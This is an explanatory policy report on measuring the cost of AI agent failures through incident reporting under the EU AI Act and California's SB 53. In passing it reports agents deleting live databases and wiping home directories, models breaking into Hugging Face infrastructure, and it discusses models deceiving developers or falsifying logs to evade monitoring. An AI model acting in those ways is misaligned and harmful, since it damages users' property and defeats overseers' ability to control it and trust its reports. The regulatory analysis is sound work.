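# Incident reporting and the cost of AI agent failures

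## What would a useful record of an AI agent's failure contain?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and keep records, but agents sometimes fail badly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents deleted live company databases and wiped users' home directories in 2025 and 2026, in some cases with a single command. Nobody knows what such failures cost in total. The obvious way to find out is incident reporting, which means collecting accounts of failures from the people who caused, suffered or saw them. Whether those accounts could be used to calculate a total depends on what each record contains.

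### The parties to a failure

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the notes to a survey of 30 agent products at the end of 2025, lists four features that agents share: they work with little human oversight, plan toward a broad goal, act directly on the world through tools, and handle instructions that leave out many details. Most have a language model at the core, surrounded by scaffolding, the code that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does none until a person follows it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system in ways nobody intended and left the machine unusable.

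Suppose a clothing retailer asks an agent to tidy up its order records, and the agent deletes the live database. Three vendors are involved: one trained the model, another wrote the scaffolding and sold the finished agent, and a third rents out the servers that held the database and possibly its backups. The retailer is the deployer, because it decided to use the agent and gave it permission to change records. The failure also affects the retailer's customers, who are waiting for their parcels and may never have heard of the agent.

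When an AI agent's failure loses a retailer's orders, each company involved has part of the evidence. The company that sold the agent may hold the agent trace, which is the stored record of the agent's prompts, steps, tool calls and results. The hosting company can find out whether a backup survived. Only the retailer knows what the lost orders were worth. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that no single actor in the supply chain has a complete picture of the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model runs inside a particular agent with particular tools.

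Contracts make it even less likely that the party holding the evidence also bears the cost. Vendors often disclaim liability for consequential damages, the losses that follow from a product's failure, such as a week of missed sales. Xu and colleagues note that this leaves users with uncompensated losses. The retailer therefore knows what the failure cost, while the vendors know, or could find out, why it happened, so a report from only one side will usually omit either the cause or the cost.

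### Hazards, near misses and incidents

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. The retailer created one when it gave the agent permission to delete live records, even if the agent never used that permission. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm or loss but did not, as when the agent issues the delete command and the database rejects it. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or loss.

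Other sources define "incident" differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the word only for actual harm and classifies near misses as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses it for both harmful events and near misses. Incident counts from different sources therefore cannot be compared without first sorting the events by a common definition.

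The line between a near miss and an incident is also less clear than the definitions suggest. If the retailer restores its database from a backup in two hours and no customer notices, most engineers would probably call that a near miss. But somebody spent two hours on the repair, so anyone adding up costs would count it as a cheap incident. Thousands of these might cost more in total than the single disaster that makes the news.

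### What a failure costs

| Kind of cost | In the retailer's case | Who could put a figure on it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair labour | Hours spent stopping the agent and rebuilding the database | Retailer and vendors |
| Lost data | Orders that no backup holds | Retailer |
| Downtime | Sales missed while the shop is offline | Retailer |
| Refunds and compensation | Money back for orders that never arrive | Retailer |
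| Legal cost | Lawyers, settlements, fines | Retailer, vendors, insurers |
| Losses to third parties | A supplier's unsold stock | The supplier |
| Physical or psychological harm | Distress over a missing order; in other settings, injury or death | Nobody at a market price; an assessor can grade it |

Insurers divide these costs by who suffers them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, separate first-party losses, where an agent damages the policyholder's own systems, data or operations, from liability, where it harms a customer, business partner or member of the public who then sues. A deployer tends to see its own losses quickly and other people's only when someone complains. That is a real gap, because the people harmed in AI incidents are often not the system's users at all, according to research that Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cite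 in *Whose Risks Count?*

A useful record should give the gross loss, meaning the full cost of an event before deducting insurance payments and other recoveries, because a payout only moves the loss to someone else. Compensation does the same, so if a vendor pays the retailer $50,000 towards $80,000 of damage, the event still cost $80,000. Anyone adding up accurate reports from both companies would get $130,000 unless the records showed who paid whom.

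Injury and distress have no market price, so a record has to grade their severity. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health. They count financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. That may suit a legal definition, but it means one category can cover both a wiped disk and bad press coverage.

### Expected loss

The arithmetic that connects single failures to a total is short:

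*expected loss per task = failures per task × average loss per failure*

Suppose a vendor's customers run a million tasks in a month, and 50 of them end in losses totaling $200,000. The failure rate is 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00005 per task. The average loss is $4,000, and the expected loss is 20 cents per task. A deployer can budget for failures by multiplying the expected loss by the number of tasks it plans to run. Trout and colleagues use the same calculation, severity × probability × usage, as the core of an insurance premium.

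If we have only a list of incidents instead of the full information, both terms on the right-hand side are unknown. The list might include five of the 50 failures, with a sum of money for one of them. It omits the number of tasks, so the failure rate has no denominator, and five failures in a million tasks would produce the same list as five in ten thousand. It also omits the other 45 failures, so the numerator is too low by an unknown factor. How far statistics can correct for that is a separate subject. The average loss rests on one case, probably an expensive one, since expensive failures attract notice.

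Trout and colleagues say that public incident databases rarely, if ever, give exact dollar costs. According to Xu and colleagues, the closed claim histories that an insurer would normally start from do not yet exist for agents.

Even a correct average doesn't show how large individual losses are. An agent that loses $20 on one task in a hundred has an expected loss of 20 cents per task, and so does an agent that loses $2 million on one task in ten million. A small firm can absorb repeated $20 losses but might not survive a $2 million one. This is a reason to record the loss from each event as well as the mean.

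Risk also depends on the customer, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 agent episodes for customers ranging from read-only analysts to financial operations. When the premium depended only on which product a customer used, low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial deployments received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. These sums come from a simulator and are weak evidence about real prices.

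### Six tests of usable data

According to Trout and colleagues, an insurance market depends on data about what goes wrong, why, how often and at what cost. A collection of incident reports can supply this data if each report names the cause and gives either the financial loss or a severity rating, and if the collection has a fixed reporting threshold, known completeness, a measure of exposure, and access for analysts.

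An incident record can easily omit how much money was lost. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for the OECD's member countries and others to adopt. The mandatory criteria include the type of harm and a severity grade, but economic losses, deaths and injuries fall under an optional one. The grades run from "hazard" to "disaster", and each jurisdiction may decide what counts as "serious". A reporter could therefore complete every mandatory field without stating whether the failure cost $5,000 or $5 million.

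A reporting threshold is the level of harm or loss below which nobody has to report an event. It can be high or low, but it has to stay the same over time, and everyone has to interpret it the same way. If companies must report every loss above $10,000, readers know the smallest loss the total includes, whereas a rule to report "serious" losses leaves the cutoff to each company's lawyers. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

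Records also need a consistent rule for what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes it as unsettled whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. This matters for agents because, according to Trout and colleagues, three model developers account for over 80% of deployments. One faulty model update could therefore appear as a single incident at the developer and as thousands among deployers.

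A useful record would name a more specific cause than "the agent made a mistake". Poisoned training data, a malicious instruction on a web page and badly written standing instructions could all lead an agent to delete a database, but each calls for a different remedy, often from a different company. Other deployers also need to know the cause to judge whether they should expect the same loss. Some causes are specific to agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, concludes that reports of agents' security incidents need to capture autonomy, delegation, memory and the interactions between agents.

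Complete reporting is unrealistic, but an analyst can work with a collection that holds only half of all events, provided someone knows roughly what share it holds. Aviation sometimes has such estimates. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems.

A comparable figure for agents would be hard to produce, because agents often keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong output. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies also rarely disclose incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds against the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

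Exposure is the amount of agent use in which failures could occur, measured in tasks, hours or some other unit. Insurers usually use a firm's size or revenue instead. Trout and colleagues call these proxies crude because they don't distinguish a firm that occasionally runs a document summariser from one that runs many customer-service agents. They would prefer direct measures, such as the number of calls to a model. Yet neither their list of fields for an incident database nor the OECD framework includes the amount of use. The closest field is an optional one in the OECD framework for breadth of deployment, which ranges from "pilot project" to "widespread".

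Incident reports may omit exposure because it consists mostly of tasks that went well, which nobody reports. Someone has to collect the figure separately. The tasks also have to be alike for a comparison to be useful. Answering an email and migrating a database each count as one task, so Xu and colleagues would compare agents only within a defined role with limited permissions.

Finally, people outside the office where a record is filed must be able to use it. Developers and deployers have detailed logs of only their own failures, while academic and non-profit groups study the whole industry but see only public information. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act go to the authorities and not to the public. Researchers or insurers could do a good deal with anonymised records, even unpublished ones, as long as the sums, causes and dates are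 kept.

### Four reporting systems and their purposes

Four kinds of reporting might supply such records. The EU AI Act requires providers, those who develop AI systems and place them on the market under their own names, to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems to national authorities. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state government. Confidential near-miss reporting would copy the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Aviation workers use that system to report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and they receive some protection from penalties. Companies also voluntarily publish postmortems, which describe a failure, its causes and its remedies.

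None of these is mainly meant to measure cost. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what AI incident reports are for, and Wei and Heim observe that two of the proposed purposes, learning and accountability, can conflict. If the aim is to warn of catastrophe, officials need fast notice of a few alarming events. California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody loses money. The deletion of the retailer's database, which hurt nobody, would not ordinarily qualify.

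To learn from a failure, engineers need a candid, detailed account of how it unfolded, and a near miss that caused no losses may teach them as much as an expensive incident. An investigator assigning blame has to establish who broke which duty, and can often do that without learning what the customers lost.

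## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or border control, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Both duties apply to providers that place such a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

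The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives Article 73 four aims: early warning of dangerous systems, accountability for providers, quick corrective action by the authorities, and public trust. The reports could also provide loss figures, although collecting them is not one of these aims. That depends on which failures providers must report and what information they must include.

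### Four kinds of serious harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, but the European Commission interprets it broadly to include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Almost any agent failure would therefore count as an incident, and whether it is a serious one depends almost entirely on whether it leads to one of the four harms.

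Point (a) covers death or serious harm to a person's health. The draft guidance counts life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital, and temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function as serious harm. Psychological disease counts if it keeps someone from significant activities in their life, so distress over a missing parcel would not count.

Point (b) covers disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. Most of the Commission's examples of irreversible disruption are physical, such as contaminated water or a substation that would take years to replace, but they also include the loss of essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that cannot be reliably restored. If an agent wiped a hospital's patient records and the backups were gone too, the incident could therefore meet point (b). It would not if engineers restored everything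 after a week of cancelled operations, however much money the hospital lost.

Point (c) covers breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't use the word "serious", but the Commission's draft interprets it as requiring providers to report only breaches that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One example in the draft is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender.

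Point (d) is serious harm to property or the environment.

For all four, a failure counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. The failure can cause harm indirectly through a human decision, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and gives the wrong treatment. The European Commission excludes incidents due to users' own unexpected errors, and those in which the user went beyond both the system's intended purpose and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Vendors of agents could rely heavily on these exclusions, since they usually decide whether to file. When an agent deletes a database after an employee gave it permissions that were far too broad, the vendor can call that the employee's error.

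### Serious harm to property

Most of the losses from a deleted retail database would have to qualify as harm to property under point (d). The Act sets no threshold for when such harm is serious. The European Commission's draft guidance lists several factors to weigh: the cost of repair or replacement, cultural or historical significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, whether the property can be restored, and ripple effects on related operations. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. Under the draft, the amount of money is not decisive but should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

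Because the threshold is a percentage of the purchase price, it varies from object to object. It is €100 for a €2,000 laptop and €200,000 for a €4 million production line. A fault that stopped the production line and cost €150,000 to repair would fall below the threshold, while a €150 fault that stopped the laptop would exceed it. Adding up the reported losses would therefore give a total with no known minimum size for the losses it includes.

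The rule is even harder to apply to data. A retailer does not buy its order records, so they have no purchase price. The draft's passage on property mentions neither data nor purely financial losses such as missed sales and refunds. However, the OECD paper by Perset and Aranda classifies financial harm as harm to property, and the Commission says it wants to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible. A provider could argue either way about whether it has to report, but not reporting would cost less.

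### From the failure to the authority

If an employer discovers that its recruitment agent has been rejecting women, Article 26(5) of the Act requires the employer, as deployer, to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules). The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

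The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If that country is hard to establish, as it may be for an agent that runs in the cloud, the draft guidance uses the deployer's place of business instead. *Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. A provider that doesn't yet know enough may send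 an incomplete report and finish it later.

The text does not make it entirely clear whose awareness starts the reporting period. It refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", which may cover only deployers who have taken over the provider's duty. If the deployer's knowledge always counts, a deployer who takes the full 24 hours to pass on news of an infrastructure failure leaves the provider one day to report it.

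After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the cause. Under the European Commission's draft, such alterations can include software updates and changes to log files. The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, so in principle the Commission will have a record of them all.

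Other EU laws take precedence over much of Article 73, which will narrow what must be reported under it. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission applies this rule to much of finance and to the operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supply, which EU resilience and cybersecurity laws already cover. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices. Article 73 does not apply to cars, aircraft or ships.

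The Act's shortest deadline is for disruption of critical infrastructure, but on the Commission's reading, the provider of an AI system that manages a power grid would report only rights violations. The draft's example is a system that cuts power to low-income areas first. If the same system caused an ordinary blackout, the operator would report it under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. A different authority would therefore hold the record of the blackout's effects, on a different form.

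### Which reports go to the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that, among other changes, the law expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either class must report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider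 or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm happened. Among systems built on a company's own model, national authorities still supervise those that relate to regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and some that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

Who receives an incident report about an agent will often depend on who owns the underlying model. A model developer that sells its own recruitment agent reports incidents to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a similar agent on the same model reports them to the national authority in each country where they occur. Anyone measuring how often the model fails in recruitment would need both sets of reports.

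### When Article 73 starts to matter

The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027).

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Parliament and Council delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply yet. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in Section 3, so it is also delayed.

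Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also amended, exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent that went on sale this year would therefore be exempt from Article 73 now, and would remain exempt after December 2027 unless its design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030 in any case. The legislators did not state how these changes affect incident reporting, but probably nobody has to file an Article 73 report before 2 December 2027.

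How long agents keep the exemption depends on what counts as a "significant change" to their design. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent without renaming the product, and the Omnibus does not settle whether that is a significant change. If it is, most agents will lose the exemption quickly. If it isn't, an agent could remain outside the reporting system even though it behaves quite differently from the version that first qualified for the exemption.

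The Omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to Article 73 and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

### Reports on general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) is already in effect, and the Omnibus did not change it. Providers of models with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI has told the AI Office about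 the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and a model is one component of a system. The Commission relies on separate guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill this gap. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way for providers to show compliance.

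act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out what the Code's signatories promise. They report infrastructure disruption within two days, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. These periods match Article 73. The Code adds a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Article 73 has no such category. After the initial report the provider sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It keeps the documents for at least five years.

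Providers may combine several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. This reduces paperwork, but it means there can be fewer reports than incidents, so an analyst would have to open each report to count the incidents.

### What the two forms contain

The European Commission has written a template for each duty. The template for Article 73 is *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The template for general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The table's right-hand column follows the Code's list of required information, as given by act legal.

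| Information | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Receiving authority, reference number, contact details, initial or final report, other laws under which the provider has reported | No item in the Code's list |
| Dates | Incident, detection, awareness that it was reportable | Start and end, or best estimates |
| Product | EU database number, name, purpose, model, serial number, software version | The model involved |
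| Harm | Category of harm, description of effects | Resulting harm, victim or affected group |
| Number of people affected | Estimated number of users | None |
| Sum of money | None | None |
| Amount of use | None | None |
| Cause | Likely cause, then root cause | Chain of events; root cause, with the model's inputs and outputs and any failed safeguards |
| Evidence | None | Description of the material that shows the model's involvement |
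| Response | Remedial action, further investigations, review of the risk assessment | Action by the provider, recommendations to authorities |
| Near misses | None | Connected patterns from monitoring, such as near-miss data |

Neither has a place for a sum of money. A provider could mention the loss when it describes the effects of the incident, but it doesn't have to, and figures scattered through free text are hard to add up. Yet the European Commission says in a footnote to the draft guidance that judgements of seriousness should generally take the monetary value of the harm into account. A provider may therefore have to estimate the loss to decide whether to report, even though there is no set place to enter the estimate.

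Only the high-risk form has a field for the number of people affected, and that field records the number of users. If an employer's recruitment agent wrongly rejects 3,000 applicants, a provider that took the field literally would enter 1, because the employer is the only user.

Neither form includes the amount of use, so authorities can't calculate a failure rate from either one alone. They might be able to make a rough estimate if they requested sales figures or usage logs and matched them with the EU database number. Near-miss data in reports on general-purpose models could also help, but providers only have to include patterns they can reasonably connect to the serious incident they are reporting.

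Both forms cover the cause of an incident better than they cover anything else. The model form would be more useful to someone trying to prevent a repeat, because it calls for the inputs that led to the harmful output. The European Commission's high-risk form seems designed for physical products, with fields for a lot number, a firmware version and a "manufacturer awareness date". It has no separate field for the general-purpose model underneath an agent, the tools the agent could use or the permissions it held. If one faulty model update caused the same failure in 50 agents from 50 providers, officials would have to spot the connection in the free text.

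### Three agents

Whether these reporting requirements apply to a particular agent depends on the high-risk list in Annex III. According to COBALT, a law firm, the list includes recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, law enforcement, border control, biometrics and access to essential services.

Writing software is not a high-risk use under the Act, so if a coding agent deletes a retailer's live database, Article 73 requires no report, however large the loss. The same would probably be true if the agent worked for a power company. Safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but the European Parliament and Council narrowed that term in the Omnibus to systems whose purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or user assistance don't qualify. A coding agent sold to automate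 engineering work is therefore not a safety component, even if it causes a city-wide blackout.

The company that trained the coding agent's model might still have to report the loss under Article 55(1)(c), since that duty is not limited to a list of uses. It would have to report only if the loss counted as serious harm to property and the company found out about it. The retailer does not have to tell anyone, because Article 26(5) applies only to high-risk systems.

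A shop's customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds is not high-risk either. If it pays a thousand customers refunds they were not owed, the shop bears the loss and does not have to report it under Article 73. The agent would be high-risk if its job included deciding who is creditworthy. A pattern of refusals in mostly minority neighbourhoods would then be a reportable breach of rights, and the European Commission gives a nearly identical example. A bank would still not have to report purely financial losses from the same agent under the AI Act, because EU rules on financial firms have their own incident reports.

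The recruitment agent is the only one of the three whose ordinary work is listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or rights, and the provider makes that assessment itself. A provider might claim the exemption for an agent that only books interviews, but would have a much weaker case for one that ranks candidates. If the ranking agent systematically excluded women, its provider would have at most 15 days to report it. If the same agent sent 200 new employees contracts with the wrong salary, and the employer paid €500,000 to correct the error, none of the four harms in Article 3(49) would obviously apply. Article 73 would therefore produce reports of discrimination by recruitment agents, but very few reports of what the agents' mistakes cost employers.

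### Who can see the reports

Reports under Article 73 go to a market surveillance authority or the AI Office, and national authorities notify the Commission of each incident. If a report concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority also informs the national bodies that enforce those rights. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, may evaluate how the reporting works. Reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

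Insurers and researchers are not among the recipients, and Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports or even annual totals. Outsiders may learn about some cases through enforcement, because the Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, with the names of the parties and the main content. Those cases would be a small and unrepresentative selection. Sharing between authorities is not well developed yet. The draft guidance's section on how the Commission will alert other authorities to an incident consists of one unfinished line.

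Many of the terms in Article 3(49) are vague or undefined, according to DLA Piper (2025), and industry has widely criticised them because firms cannot build a reporting process around them. The Commission has responded with draft guidance. Article 73(7) required it to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published the draft and a reporting template for high-risk systems on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's website still presented the guidance as a draft in May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

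The draft resolves only part of the complaint. It defines "immediately" as 24 hours for deployers and counts a stay in hospital as serious. But the European Commission sets no number for a "large scale" breach of rights. It also gives a single wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect causation, so the provider of a credit-scoring system could reasonably wonder whether to report one refusal or only a pattern. "Disruption in social and economic activities", one of its examples of serious infrastructure disruption, could cover an afternoon of failed card payments. The Commission has also put off explaining how Article 73 fits with the rules on reporting data breaches and cyberattacks. If providers need not file before December 2027, the Commission has about a year left to settle these points and add a field for losses to the form.

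## What must be reported under California's frontier AI law?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. The findings that open the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, but the duties that follow are much narrower. A company has to report only if it trained one of the largest models, and usually only if someone has died or been injured. This focus on model size differs from the EU's approach, which decides which high-risk systems to cover based on their purpose.

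### Who has to report

Only frontier developers must report. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training of the model. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

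The developer must itself have used that much computing power, or intend to. A start-up that builds a coding agent on another company's model is therefore not a frontier developer, and neither is the retailer that uses the agent or the company that hosts the retailer's database. If the agent deletes the retailer's orders, only the company that trained the model could have a duty to report, and it may be the last of these companies to learn of the loss.

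A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If a large frontier developer fails to report an incident, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

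### Four kinds of critical safety incident

| Event | Harm required | Is property loss enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, above $1 billion |
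| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | No loss needed |

The second and fourth kinds both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. First, the harm must reach the scale in the table and arise from a single incident. (A California Assembly committee says an earlier draft set the line at more than 100 deaths.) Second, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A $2 billion loss therefore doesn't qualify if the model did none of these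 things.

The act excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form, and from the federal government's lawful activity. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion could matter for agents, because the scaffolding around a model is other software. A developer might argue that a badly written permission setting caused the harm.

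The act does not define "loss of control." It could mean a model that copies itself to a server its developer cannot reach, or just an agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop. The ambiguity makes little difference now because the incident must also cause death or bodily injury, which excludes nearly all software accidents. It would matter a great deal if the legislature removed that requirement.

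Only the fourth kind covers near misses, such as a model falsifying logs to escape monitoring. Developers do not have to report deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 is clearer about property than the EU's draft guidance. The California Legislature defined property as "tangible or intangible", which would probably include a retailer's order records, and excluded falls in the value of a company's shares. But this definition only helps to decide whether a loss exceeds $1 billion. The bill's whistleblower protections use a second definition of critical safety incident, which includes the theft of a model's weights if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property" of any amount. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects. Legislators evidently had wording that would capture smaller losses and did not use it for the reporting duty.

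### Deadlines and the public's channel

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. The act makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and it is unclear whether a developer that has called the police must also report to the Office. If it doesn't have to, the Office's records could omit some of the most urgent cases.

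Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, and the law sets no deadline for discovering one. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise a final report. The lack of a required update would be a problem for anyone measuring costs, because lawsuits and settlements can take years and the cost of a large failure is rarely known within 15 days.

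Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office, which in principle lets deployers and victims describe harm that the developer never saw. However, the Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The channel also covers only critical safety incidents, so the retailer with the deleted database could not use it. Outsiders would find it hard to recognise some qualifying incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer.

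### What a report contains

The Office's reporting system must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list does not include a loss figure, the number of people harmed, the cause, the amount of use or even the name of the model, although a developer would presumably mention some of this in its description. The EU's form for high-risk systems does include the product and the root cause.

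The second item, the reason an incident qualifies, might occasionally show how much the incident cost. A developer that reports an incident because property losses exceeded $1 billion has to give that as the reason, so the Office learns the minimum loss. If the incident qualifies because of an injury, the developer could leave out the financial damage. The act lists what the reporting system must include and does not forbid further questions, so the Office could probably add an optional field for losses without new legislation.

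The date and the question about internal use are the easiest items to analyse. Internal use means the developer's own use of a model, for example to write code or run experiments. Answers to that question could show whether serious incidents tend to start with developers or with their customers.

### The annual summary

The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's Public Records Act, so researchers cannot request them. The Attorney General and the Office may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, a list that does not include insurers or academics. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

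From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous annual report. It sends the annual report to the Legislature and the Governor. The records exemption applies to incident reports but not to the annual report, so a researcher should be able to obtain it.

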